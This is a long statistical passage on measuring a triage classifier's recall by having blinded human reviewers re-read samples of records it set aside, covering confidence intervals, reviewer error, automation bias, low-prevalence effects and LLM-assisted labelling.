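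To show a recall above 90%, the organisation has to rule out more than 42 misses, or a miss rate of about 0.23%. That takes about 1,300 readings (3 divided by 0.0023) with no misses. But if the classifier's true recall is 95%, its miss rate is 0.109%, and a sample of 1,300 contains 1.4 misses on average. Only about 24% of such samples would contain no misses, so the organisation would fail this test in about three months out of four.

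Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search and report only the point estimate have an incentive to read less. In the constructed month, a sample of 100 records contains no missed reportable cases about 90% of the time, so a monitor who read only 100 would usually report perfect recall. Reporting the lower bound removes that incentive, because finding no missed cases in 100 records would show only that recall is above about 41%.

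The table gives the lower bound for other prevalences. In each row the organisation receives 20,000 records, the classifier sets 18,400 of them aside and flags 95% of the reportable cases, and the sample contains no misses.

| Prevalence | Confirmed flagged cases | Recall shown by 200 readings | By 400 | By 1,300 | By 3,000 | Clean readings needed to show 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
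| 0.5% | 95 | 26% | 41% | 69% | 84% | 5,200 |
| 1% | 190 | 41% | 58% | 82% | 91% | 2,600 |
| 2% | 380 | 58% | 73% | 90% | 95% | 1,300 |
| 5% | 950 | 77% | 87% | 96% | 98% | 520 |

Halving the prevalence doubles the number of records that must be re-read to support the same claim, but the size of the pile barely matters if prevalence and the share flagged stay the same, because the possible misses and the confirmed cases grow together. The rule of three overstates the largest figure, 5,200, which the exact calculation would reduce to about 4,400.

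At a prevalence of 0.5% there are only 5 misses to find, so re-reading 400 records finds none of them in about 90% of months. That result looks reassuring, but it shows only that recall is above 41%.

### Choosing a sample size in advance

Many lawyers use a standard sample of about 385 documents, expecting a margin of error of five points either way. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that to give that margin for recall, the sample must contain 385 *relevant* documents. At a prevalence of 2%, reviewers would have to read 19,250 randomly chosen records, nearly the whole month's intake, to find that many. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on software that scans records of AI agents' test runs, accepts about 100 true cases. That gives a margin of about 8.5 points when recall is near 85%, but reviewers here would still have to read 5,000 records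 to find that many.

The figure of 385 assumes a recall of 50%, which requires the largest sample. If recall is 95%, the usual formula gives only about 73 reportable cases for a five-point margin of error, or about 3,650 records drawn from the whole intake. Sampling from just the low-priority records reduces this number only slightly, because missed cases are scarce under either design.

In Tang and colleagues' method, staff guess how many misses the pile contains by adding up the software's predicted probabilities. They then calculate the interval that each feasible sample size would give and choose the smallest sample that is precise enough. The probabilities are too unreliable to measure recall, as the previous section explained, but here a bad guess only makes the result less precise, because the final estimate comes from the readings. If staff correctly guess 20 misses, their formula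 gives an interval of about 25 points either side for 400 readings, 10 points for 1,300, and 5 points for about 3,200.

Bat-Leah starts instead from the recall that the organisation wants to demonstrate. Her search has found 4,000 relevant documents, and the target is 75%:

1. Work out how many misses the target allows. Here it is 4,000 / 0.75 − 4,000, or about 1,333.
2. Divide by the number of unread documents to get the highest acceptable miss rate, 1.33%.
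3. Choose a sample large enough that, at the miss rate one expects, the upper end of the interval stays below that limit. For an expected rate of 0.65%, this takes 1,078 readings with no more than 7 misses.

This is better than a fixed sample size, but it doesn't account for how often an adequate search would fail. If the true miss rate were the expected 0.65%, a sample of 1,078 would contain more than 7 misses about 40% of the time. The organisation should also calculate the chance of passing when the classifier is as good as it hopes.

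The next table does this for the constructed example, with a target of recall above 90% at 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance of passing if true recall is 95%. The larger samples are meant to be spread over a year.

| Misses allowed in the sample | Readings needed | Chance of passing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,300 | 24% |
| 1 | 2,070 | 34% |
| 3 | 3,380 | 50% |
| 5 | 4,580 | 62% |
| 10 | 7,390 | 81% |

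A test that permits no misses requires the fewest readings but is also the least useful. For a reasonable chance of confirming that a good classifier is good, the organisation needs about 7,400 readings a year, or roughly 620 a month. A monthly sample of 400 gives 4,800 readings a year, which allows five misses and lowers that chance to about 58%. Many organisations will be able to manage 620 readings a month, but a lower target is also defensible if they set it before they see the results.

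Reviewers also have to decide in advance when to stop reading. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, study lawyers who recalculate estimated recall after every batch and stop the first time it reaches the target. Because an estimate that is too high by chance can end the search early, true recall at the stopping point tends to fall below the target. In their simplest example, with a 50% target and only 10 relevant documents in the test sample, the search stops at a true recall of about 45% on average.

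The equivalent in monthly monitoring is to draw a second sample because the first contained a miss. Suppose true recall is only 90%. A single sample of 1,300 records has a 5% chance of containing no misses and passing the test. If staff discard each failed sample and draw another, up to four samples in all, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 19%. Staff may still extend a sample, but they have to write the rule for extending it beforehand and count every record they read.

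### Pooling twelve months

Over a year of identical months, reviewers read 4,800 of 220,800 low-priority records, and staff confirm 4,560 flagged cases. The classifier misses 240 cases, and about five of them appear in the samples. If reviewers find exactly five, the sampled miss rate is 0.104%, which implies 230 misses and a recall of 4,560 / 4,790, or 95%. The exact 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 75 to 536, so recall is between about 89% and 98%.

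This result is much more useful than any single month's. It is valid for the year even if recall varied from month to month, provided every record had the same chance of selection. If the organisation reads 400 records every month while the volume changes, that chance differs between months. In a month with 36,800 low-priority records, each miss found represents an estimated 92 misses instead of 46, so staff have to weight the misses by month before adding them, and the simple interval no longer applies exactly. Reviewers must also have used the same definition of a reportable case all year.

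Using the pooled figure to estimate *current* recall requires the much stronger assumption that neither the classifier nor the incoming records have changed. Suppose the classifier misses 10 cases a month for eleven months and then 130 in December, after a new product launches. The total is again 240, so the expected pooled estimate is still about 95%, even though recall was 97% through November and 75% in December.

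The monthly counts would contain some evidence of the change, since December's sample would have about three misses on average and each earlier month's about 0.2. An organisation should therefore keep the monthly figures as well as the pooled one, because the alarm rules in a later section use them. It should also start a new pool whenever it installs a new model version or changes the threshold. A company that retrains its model every quarter may then never collect enough readings to show a recall above 90% for any one version.

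### Exact, approximate and Bayesian intervals

Statisticians have several ways of putting an interval around recall. When misses are this scarce, the methods give noticeably different answers.

An *exact interval* includes every number of misses that could plausibly have produced the observed sample. To get the interval for recall, staff put the two ends of this interval into the recall formula. This is simple in the monthly check because people have examined every flagged record, so only the number of misses is uncertain. At least 95% of intervals built this way will contain the true value, whatever it is, but they are usually wider than necessary. Webber shows that for a simple percentage estimated from samples of 20, exact 95% intervals contain the true value 97.7% of the time on average.

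The *normal approximation* sets the interval at the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well only when the sample contains plenty of misses. If there are none, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, with both limits at 100%. The method can also produce impossible values. In a 2009 exercise in which teams searched for legal documents, it put the upper limit of one team's recall at 107%, even though the team had missed several documents known to be relevant.

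A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what one believes about the miss rate before re-reading any records. The re-read results then update that distribution. The prior that Webber recommends has roughly the same influence as having already seen half a miss and half a correctly set-aside record. The updated distribution gives a probability for each possible number of misses. A computer draws many values from it and converts each to recall, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recall values.

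The table applies all three methods, with two-sided 95% intervals.

| Method | No misses in 400 | One miss in 400 | Five misses in 4,800 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 71% to 108% | 91% to 99% |
| Exact | 69% to 100% | 60% to 99.7% | 89% to 98% |
| Bayesian, with Webber's prior | 77% to 100% | 64% to 99% | 90% to 98% |

The exact and Bayesian methods nearly agree when there are five misses. When there are none, the Bayesian lower limit on recall is eight percentage points higher than the exact one, and much of that gap comes from the prior. A uniform prior, which treats every miss rate as equally likely beforehand, would lower the Bayesian limit from 77% to about 70%. Readers therefore need to know which prior was used to interpret a Bayesian interval for a month with no misses.

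Webber compared nine approximate and Bayesian methods by simulation. He generated document collections with a known recall, drew repeated samples from each, and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true recall. For collections like those in large lawsuits, intervals from the normal approximation contained it 86% of the time. A common correction is to add imaginary documents of each kind to the counts; adding one gave 90%, and adding two gave 83%. Treating recall as a simple percentage of the relevant documents sampled gave the lowest figure, 70%. The Bayesian methods averaged 95%, as did a method based on the ratio of two percentages. When reviewers had sampled a large part of a small collection, only the Bayesian methods designed for finite collections stayed at 95%. Among those, Webber preferred the one in the table because its errors were the most evenly split between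 too high and too low.

These results justify dropping the normal approximation, but they are weaker evidence for using the Bayesian interval in monthly monitoring. Recall in the lawsuit simulations averaged 33% and never exceeded 84%, and reviewers read about 3,200 unretrieved documents on average, so misses were far more plentiful than they are here. Webber also tested only the average performance of two-sided intervals, and he notes that an exact method is necessary when someone requires a guaranteed minimum. The exact one-sided bound is probably the best choice for a claim to a regulator that recall exceeds some floor. The Bayesian interval is reasonable for an internal monthly chart.

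### Cases lost after the classifier flagged them

Some lawyers object to estimating recall from the discarded documents alone, which they call elusion-only testing, because the estimate assumes that people classified all the other documents correctly. Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs in several large US lawsuits, makes this case in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* with a hypothetical collection of five million documents. Software discards four million and sends one million to human reviewers, who mark 250,000 as relevant and reject 750,000. The parties then sample all three groups.

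| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked relevant by reviewers | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Testing only the unread documents gives a recall of 76% (250,000 / 330,000). The full calculation gives 37% (225,000 / 605,000), mainly because the reviewers rejected so many relevant documents.

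Forrest's error rates are invented, and rejecting 300,000 relevant documents would be unusually bad performance. But he also cites a 2024 comparison by Maura Grossman and four colleagues on a real collection, in which the narrower test overstated recall by 16 to 36 points in some instances. In one, it gave 91% where the fuller method gave 55%. He also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which a test of the discarded documents gave 100% recall, while an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier decisions found 64%. Redgrave regards the two figures as compatible because they measure different things.

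Courts have begun to require the broader sample. In a lawsuit against Uber and another over insulin prices, judges rejected proposals to test only the discarded documents. The judge in the insulin case said the proposed method risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". Both courts turned to the three-part sampling that Grossman had devised as a special master in the Illinois chicken case.

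The objection is correct for the recall of a whole process but applies less directly to the recall of a classifier. In Forrest's example, the software sent reviewers 525,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents, or 87%. The narrow test's 76% is therefore too low for the software alone and far too high for the software and reviewers together, whose recall was 37%. An organisation that retrained the software because of the 37% figure would leave the larger source of missed documents, the reviewers' decisions, unchanged.

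So far, the constructed month has included no reportable cases that staff dismissed. Suppose instead that the flagged records contained 420 reportable cases, of which staff confirmed 380 and wrongly dismissed 40. With 20 misses among the low-priority records, the classifier flagged 420 of 440 cases, so its recall is 95.5%. But the organisation reported only 380 of the 440, or 86%. The usual formula gives 95%, which is close to the classifier's recall but nine points above the organisation's.

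An organisation can check for this with little re-reading by sampling the flagged records that staff dismissed. In this example, 40 of the 1,220 dismissed records are reportable, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three of them, while a sample of 100 from the low-priority pile would usually contain none.

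## How should reviewers re-read blind, and how do their errors affect recall?

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are always right. Real reviewers miss some reportable cases and wrongly mark some harmless records as reportable. Wrongly marking harmless records distorts the recall estimate far more than missing reportable cases, because reportable cases are so rare among the low-priority records. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless record in 200 as reportable, the constructed month's 95% recall would appear to be about 78%.

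An organisation can correct most wrongly recorded misses by having a second expert check every apparent miss. Reportable cases that reviewers overlook are harder to correct, because nobody looks at those records again. To limit these oversights, the organisation has to hide the classifier's decisions from reviewers and test the reviewers on cases whose answers it already knows.

### Who reads, and what they see

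A reviewer is qualified if the organisation would trust them to make the same decision in ordinary work. For example, a drug-safety assessor could review side-effect reports, and an investigator could review bank transactions. CIOMS similarly says that when people are tested working alongside AI, their qualifications should match those of the eventual users.

Credentials don't guarantee accuracy. Oard and Webber describe an experiment in which law students judging documents for a lawsuit did little better than library science students. In another, two high-school students were more reliable than the law students who had made the original judgments. Both experiments were small, and recognising a medically serious symptom probably takes more training than recognising a relevant email. But the results are still a good reason to test reviewers on cases with known answers before relying on their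 judgments.

The review software should hide each record's score, priority label, earlier decisions and place in the queue. If the queue is sorted by score, the software also has to shuffle the records, because their order reveals the score. Investigators' notes and closing dates are easier to forget, but they are also clues, since flagged records usually have them and low-priority records don't. The safest approach is to copy only the original content into a separate screen and give each record to someone who has never handled it.

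Reviewers need the record as it stood at intake and the reporting rule in force on that date. If a patient writes again three weeks after her first letter to say she had been in hospital, a reviewer who sees the second letter will call the first one reportable, although nobody could have known that when it arrived. Known-case recall can pick up this case. If a company widens its policy on threats in June, reviewers who apply the new policy to May's records will find misses under a rule that did not yet exist.

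CIOMS recommends written guidelines for anyone labelling records, and advises leaving out older labels that followed outdated principles. Guidelines may not make reviewers agree more often. The high-school students in the experiment judged one batch from a short description of the topic and another from detailed instructions, and the detailed instructions did not improve their agreement. An organisation still needs a written rule, because without one it has no fixed standard for settling disputes.

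### How a model's advice changes a reader's judgement

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, even when other evidence contradicts it. Much of the controlled evidence for it comes from radiology, where researchers can compare a reader's verdict with what later happened to the patient.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

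| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cautions that the researchers simulated the system, so these figures can't predict how radiologists would respond to a real one. Experience may also protect readers more in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak spots in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable only 23% of the time, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated it unremarkable 63% of the time with or without AI.

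For monitoring, false reassurance matters more than false alarms. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten British screening readers examine 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. In 14 of the cases, the patient had a cancer that the AI failed to detect. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers when reading alone, but only 39% with the AI. Wrong marks apparently misled readers less than missing marks did, since readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases in which the AI marked something harmless, up from 21% without it.

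This experiment is probably the most relevant to monthly re-review, because a low-priority label resembles the absence of a mark. But it was small, and the unaided reading always came first. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers urge caution in interpreting the results of their pilot study.

Suppose, though, that a label had the same effect on people reading complaints, and that the classifier's true recall was 80%, which means 95 misses. Reviewers who hadn't seen the label would catch 71% of the misses and estimate recall at 85%, while those who had seen it would catch 39% and estimate recall at 91%. Both estimates assume that someone has removed all the false alarms.

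Advice from a language model may be more persuasive than a score, because it comes with fluent reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists received a numerical risk and a written interpretation, some of them deliberately wrong. The researchers counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, which separates deference from ordinary error. An organisation could score its own reviewers the same way. Without better evidence, it should hide from them both the score and any summary or explanation the model wrote.

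### When every record in the batch is low-priority

Hiding the score achieves little if reviewers know that the whole batch came from the low-priority pile, because they then know the classifier's decision on every record. They will also learn to expect no reportable records, since only one in 920 is reportable and someone who reads 400 a month will see one about every ten weeks.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues brought it to vision researchers' attention in 2005, after radiologists had raised the concern. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share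 of targets, raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do.

Rich and colleagues (2008) found that people miss a target more often when it is rare, even if a simple visual feature distinguishes it. CIOMS cites their work in warning that people who check a very accurate AI system may overlook its rare errors.

A classifier makes this problem worse for anyone reading the records it set aside. In the constructed month, prevalence falls from 2% across all incoming records to 0.109% in the low-priority pile, about an eighteenth as much. By contrast, Wolfe noted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if AI removed half of the cases from breast screening, prevalence among the rest would only double, from 0.4% to 0.8%.

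These experiments used images, and it isn't clear how far they apply to text. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older research on vigilance used brief signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A written complaint also stays in view, but a reader who expects to find nothing can stop after the first paragraph. The explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) could easily apply to reading.

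On the other hand, a person searching an image has to decide where to look, while a person reading a short record can read all of it. Many errors in text also come from misjudging a passage that the reader did see. The effect probably exists in text review, but its size may differ, so an organisation has to measure it on its own reviewers.

### Mixing in flagged records and known cases

The obvious remedy is to make reportable cases less rare in the batch. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people afterwards whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms.

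In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among misshapen Ls. In the ordinary version, 25 of 250 displays contained a T. Some students also did a version with 50 extra displays, all containing a T, which raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. Others got the extra displays in a single burst, and half of those contained a T. Both methods helped students find more of the original 25 Ts without a significant increase in false alarms.

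Airport software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into scans of real luggage, partly to monitor how well each screener performs.

In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for both a T and an O, and improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Similarly, if all the known cases in a batch are plain reports of hospital admission, reviewers may get better at noticing admissions but not overdoses described in slang. The organisation should therefore vary its known cases and include some that the classifier got wrong.

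For the constructed month, a batch might contain:

- 400 low-priority records, drawn at random as before
- 90 flagged records, also drawn at random, of which about 21 would be reportable
- 10 known misses from earlier months, or from labelled records that predate the classifier's launch.

About 32 of the 500 records would then be reportable, or roughly one in 16. Staff should tell reviewers that the batch is mixed, but not where each record came from. Only the 400 count towards sample-based recall, since the other 100 had a different chance of entering the batch.

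The additions also measure the reviewers' own recall, called *sensitivity* from here on to distinguish it from the classifier's, and their *specificity*, the share of harmless records they correctly clear. The known misses are particularly useful for measuring sensitivity, because flagged cases tend to be the obvious ones. Including flagged records also lets reviewers recheck those that staff dismissed, perhaps wrongly.

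Known cases have to look like the other records, because reviewers will recognise any that have old dates or come from a famous incident, and measured sensitivity will then be too high. In Becker and colleagues' final experiment, the benefit seemed to come from people expecting more targets, and feedback alone seemed to help little. If that holds for text, staff can wait until reviewers finish the batch before telling them how they did, so that nobody learns midway which records were tests.

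Adding too many reportable cases can also make reviewers flag more cases that aren't reportable. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists 758 old mammograms, half from women with cancer. The radiologists who first read these images in ordinary screening had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. In the study, the readers had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. AI advice moved them towards the AI's own settings, and their sensitivity fell to 75% while their specificity rose to 86%.

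The study's radiologists were not the original ones and lacked earlier images and medical histories, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a specificity of 67% would produce about 132 false alarms among 400 low-priority records, so it seems wise to keep the share of reportable records well below half. A modest rise in false alarms is acceptable because a second expert can catch them.

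### What reviewer error does to the estimate

Suppose reviewers have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, and read the entire low-priority pile. They find 18 of the 20 misses, but they also wrongly call about 92 of the 18,380 harmless records (0.5%) reportable. This gives 110 apparent misses, about five-sixths of them false, so estimated recall is 380 / (380 + 110), or 78%.

Changing one error rate at a time shows which matters more.

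| Reviewers' sensitivity | Reviewers' specificity | Apparent misses | Estimated recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 20 | 95% |
| 90% | 100% | 18 | 95.5% |
| 60% | 100% | 12 | 97% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 36 | 91% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 110 | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 202 | 65% |

Estimated recall rises by two points if reviewers overlook 40% of the classifier's misses, but falls by 30 points if they wrongly call 1% of harmless records reportable. Oard and Webber point out that in general reviewers' errors can't be expected to cancel out, because their net effect depends on prevalence as well as on the error rates.

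The assumed sensitivity of 90% may well be too high. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite one study in which legal reviewers found between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents, with an average of 59%, and another in which reviewers found between 46% and 54%.

Epidemiologists have a standard way to correct for such errors, the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*. If *a* is the apparent miss rate, *Se* the reviewers' sensitivity and *Sp* their specificity, then

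corrected miss rate = (*a* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

The numerator subtracts the false alarms expected if every record were harmless. The denominator allows for the misses that reviewers overlook, and for the fact that true misses can't produce false alarms. With the figures above, *a* is 0.597%, so the corrected rate is (0.00597 − 0.005) / 0.895, or 0.109%. This is the true rate, and it gives a recall of 95%.

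The correction works here because the error rates are exact and reviewers have read the entire pile. In a sample of 400, it is unreliable because each additional apparent miss changes the corrected total by 51.

| Apparent misses in 400 readings | Corrected number of misses in the pile | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −103 | 137% |
| 1 | −51 | 116% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 51 | 88% |
| 4 | 103 | 79% |

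In about 31% of months, reviewers would report zero or one apparent miss, and the correction would then give a negative estimate of misses. Pooling a year's 4,800 readings helps, but the standard error is still about 23 misses a month, compared with 9 if reviewers never erred.

Uncertainty about specificity is an even bigger problem. If the organisation believes that specificity is 99.4% when it is really 99.5%, the correction removes all the misses and estimated recall is 100%. If it believes specificity is 99.6%, estimated recall is 90%. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers would need to read about 19,000 records already known to be harmless, which is more than the whole low-priority pile.

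Oard and Webber describe a more elaborate correction by Tenenbein, in which an authoritative expert re-judges a sample of the items the reviewers judged. The standard formula for its uncertainty omits the uncertainty in the reviewers' error rates. When the organisers of a 2010 legal search exercise tried the approach, they found the expert also made mistakes.

### Adjudicating every apparent miss

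It is simpler to have a second expert, the adjudicator, check every record that a reviewer calls reportable. This adds little work, because 400 readings would produce only two or three apparent misses a month. If the adjudicator rejects all the false misses, 18 of the 110 apparent misses in the full-pile example remain, and estimated recall is 95.5%. Even an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time about both real and false misses would leave about 22, and estimated recall would be 94.6%.

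Records that a reviewer can't decide about should also go to the adjudicator. If staff drop them instead, they may exclude many of the classifier's real misses, since records that are hard for a reviewer may also be hard for the classifier.

Showing the adjudicator arguments about a record can also affect the decision. In legal search exercises that Oard and Webber describe, teams could appeal against a reviewer's judgment to a senior lawyer. In 2009, when the lawyers saw the teams' arguments, 78% of appeals succeeded, compared with 38% in 2010, when they didn't. The topics also changed between the two years, so withholding the arguments may not account for the whole drop. Some arguments probably pointed out passages that the lawyer would otherwise have missed, while others may simply have persuaded the lawyer to side with the team.

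An organisation can allow for both possibilities by having the adjudicator decide first without the reviewer's reasons and then again with them, and recording both answers. Staff should also mix in some flagged cases and some records that reviewers cleared, because otherwise the adjudicator knows that a colleague has called every record reportable.

The adjudicator should preferably not have read the same batch. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues report how many cases radiologists flagged before and after a consensus discussion. In ordinary screening, the discussions dropped 11 of 17 false alarms, but also 9 of the 241 cancers that readers had flagged. In the enriched set, they dropped 11 of 318 flagged cancers but only 2 of 126 false alarms. The people who discussed the enriched set had also read it, and they probably shared its readers' expectation that cancer was common.

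This procedure is biased in the classifier's favour. Adjudication can reduce the number of misses but never increase it, because nobody rechecks the records that reviewers cleared. The bias grows as the classifier gets worse. The next table assumes perfect adjudicators.

| True recall | True misses | Estimated recall if reviewers' sensitivity is 90% | If it is 60% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 20 | 95.5% | 97% |
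| 80% | 95 | 82% | 87% |
| 50% | 380 | 53% | 63% |

With a sensitivity of 60%, a classifier whose true recall is 80% would pass a test that required 85%.

Adjudicating the cleared records as well would in principle remove the bias, but it would find very few misses. With a monthly sample of 400, reviewers with 90% sensitivity would overlook a miss about once in two years, so the adjudicator would have to re-read about 9,000 cleared records to find one.

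The practical answer is to divide the number of adjudicated misses by the reviewers' sensitivity, as measured on known cases. In the first row of the table, this gives 18 / 0.9, which is the correct 20. Unlike the correction for specificity, it is stable. Suppose reviewers recognise 27 of the 30 known misses that staff plant over three months. The exact 95% interval for their sensitivity is wide, from 73% to 98%, but anywhere in that range the corrected recall is between about 94% and 95%. (This covers only the uncertainty about sensitivity. The much larger uncertainty from sampling remains.)

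The lower bound on recall needs the same adjustment. After 400 readings with no misses found, the bound was 73%, assuming reviewers never overlook a case. It falls to 71% if reviewers catch 90% of cases, and to 62% if they catch 60%.

All of this depends on the known cases being as hard to recognise as the real misses. If reviewers recognise 90% of the known cases but only 60% of the real misses, a classifier with a true recall of 80% still appears to have a recall of 86%. This is the best reason for including past misses in the batch as well as flagged cases. Including them only partly solves the problem, because they are only the misses that somebody eventually noticed.

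Recall is also biased upward if the adjudicator is stricter about what counts as reportable than the people who examine flagged records. Borderline cases would then count as reportable when the classifier flagged them and as harmless when it didn't. Staff could detect this by mixing flagged cases into the adjudicator's work, because the adjudicator would reject an unusual number of them.

### Second readers and disagreement

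The organisation could instead have two people read every record independently and send the adjudicator any record that either calls reportable. If each has a sensitivity of 90% and their errors are unrelated, together they find 99% of the misses. In practice, the second reader probably adds less, because both will tend to overlook the same difficult cases. Becker and colleagues note that experiments have given conflicting results on whether double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect.

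Reading 400 records twice takes as much work as reading 800 records once. Reading 800 once lowers the standard error of estimated misses from about 30 to about 21, while reading 400 twice barely changes it. New records are therefore a better use of time for estimating recall. Reading part of the batch twice is still worthwhile because it shows how consistently reviewers apply the rule.

The simplest measure of consistency, the share of records on which two people agree, is almost useless when reportable cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers each call 4 of 400 records reportable, and only one record is on both lists. They agree on 394 records, or 98.5%. More informative measures are:

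- *Positive agreement*, which is twice the number of records that both call reportable, divided by the total number of reportable verdicts. Here it is 2 / 8, or 25%.
- *Cohen's kappa*, which compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce. These reviewers would agree on 98.02% of records by chance, so kappa is (98.5 − 98.02) / (100 − 98.02), or 0.24. Perfect agreement would give 1.

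Both figures would change substantially if the reviewers agreed on one more record, so an organisation should calculate them over several months. It also shouldn't compare figures from a mixed batch with those from a batch of only low-priority records, since Oard and Webber found that agreement tends to look better on samples with more relevant documents.

In one summary of document review studies, positive agreement averaged about 0.5 and kappa about 0.4. Agreement depended more on the topic than on which two people reviewed the documents. In a related study, people who judged the same document twice contradicted themselves about 15% of the time. If the same is true of reportable cases, an organisation whose reviewers often disagree should probably look for a badly worded rule before it replaces a reviewer.

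Most disagreements may be plain mistakes. Grossman and Cormack re-examined decisions from a legal document review that a senior lawyer had overturned on appeal. They found that the lawyer was clearly right in almost 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, while about another 5% were arguable. But the organisers had told teams to appeal only against clear errors, so borderline documents were probably more common than these figures suggest.

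In drug safety, CIOMS states that experts may often disagree about whether the evidence shows that a drug caused a particular harm, though it gives no rate. Whether a patient was admitted to hospital is easier to settle. An organisation whose reporting rule depends on cause should therefore expect more disputed cases than one whose rule depends only on listed outcomes, such as hospital admission. CIOMS also notes that organisations differ in how sure they need to be before treating two reports as duplicates.

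If experts still disagree about some misses after adjudication, the organisation can calculate recall with and without the disputed misses. Suppose reviewers find five misses in a year's 4,800 readings, and two remain disputed. Before any correction for sensitivity, recall is about 95% if all five count and 97% if only three do.

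## Can a second model do part of the re-reading?

A second model can help choose which low-priority records people read, but it can't safely replace the human readers. If a language model labels all 18,400 low-priority records and people check each one it picks out, they will probably find far more misses than by reading 400 at random. But the second model may miss the same cases as the classifier, so that few misses turn up and recall looks better than it is. To detect this, people have to read a random sample of the records that neither model picked out.

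Organisations can also have the second model label records in place of people, or have it label every record and correct its average error using a small random sample that people check. Both are less useful here because misses are so rare.

### Labels from a model alone

Pinterest uses a language model in place of most human labelling. According to Dobi and colleagues, the model receives the content and the written policy, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Before relying on it for a policy, Pinterest compares its results with the majority verdict of three people. The company says using the model cut operating costs more than tenfold and labelling time about fifteenfold, with decisions of comparable quality. It keeps the actual violation rates confidential for sensitive policies, so outsiders can't check how well the system handles the rarest violations.

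As with human reviewers, most of the model's visible errors will be false alarms, which people can remove by checking each apparent miss. If the model catches 18 of the constructed month's 20 misses and wrongly flags 18 harmless records, people have 36 records to check. The 2 misses that neither model flagged are harder to find, because nothing distinguishes them from the other 18,362 unselected records.

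*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a model's labels with the Rogan-Gladen formula, using the model's error rates on human-labelled records. But a year of monthly samples contains only about five misses. Even if the second model caught all five, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 48% to 100%. Staff could instead measure its sensitivity on flagged cases, which are plentiful, but the classifier has already caught those, so a second model with the same weaknesses would also do well on them.

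A language model can also change when its supplier updates it, and the organisation might mistake this for a change in recall. When Pinterest's figures jump, staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send the most influential violations to experts before accepting that the jump is real.

### Correcting the model with a human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it under that name, though they note that survey statisticians have long used the same estimate for simple averages. For the low-priority pile it works as follows:

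1. The second model labels every record, 1 for reportable and 0 for harmless, and staff average the labels. With 36 records labelled 1, the average is 36 / 18,400.
2. People read a random 400 of the same records without seeing the model's labels.
3. For each of the 400, staff subtract the model's label from the person's. The difference is +1 if the model overlooked a reportable case, −1 if it raised a false alarm and 0 if the two agree.
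4. Staff add the average difference to the average from step 1, which gives the corrected miss rate.

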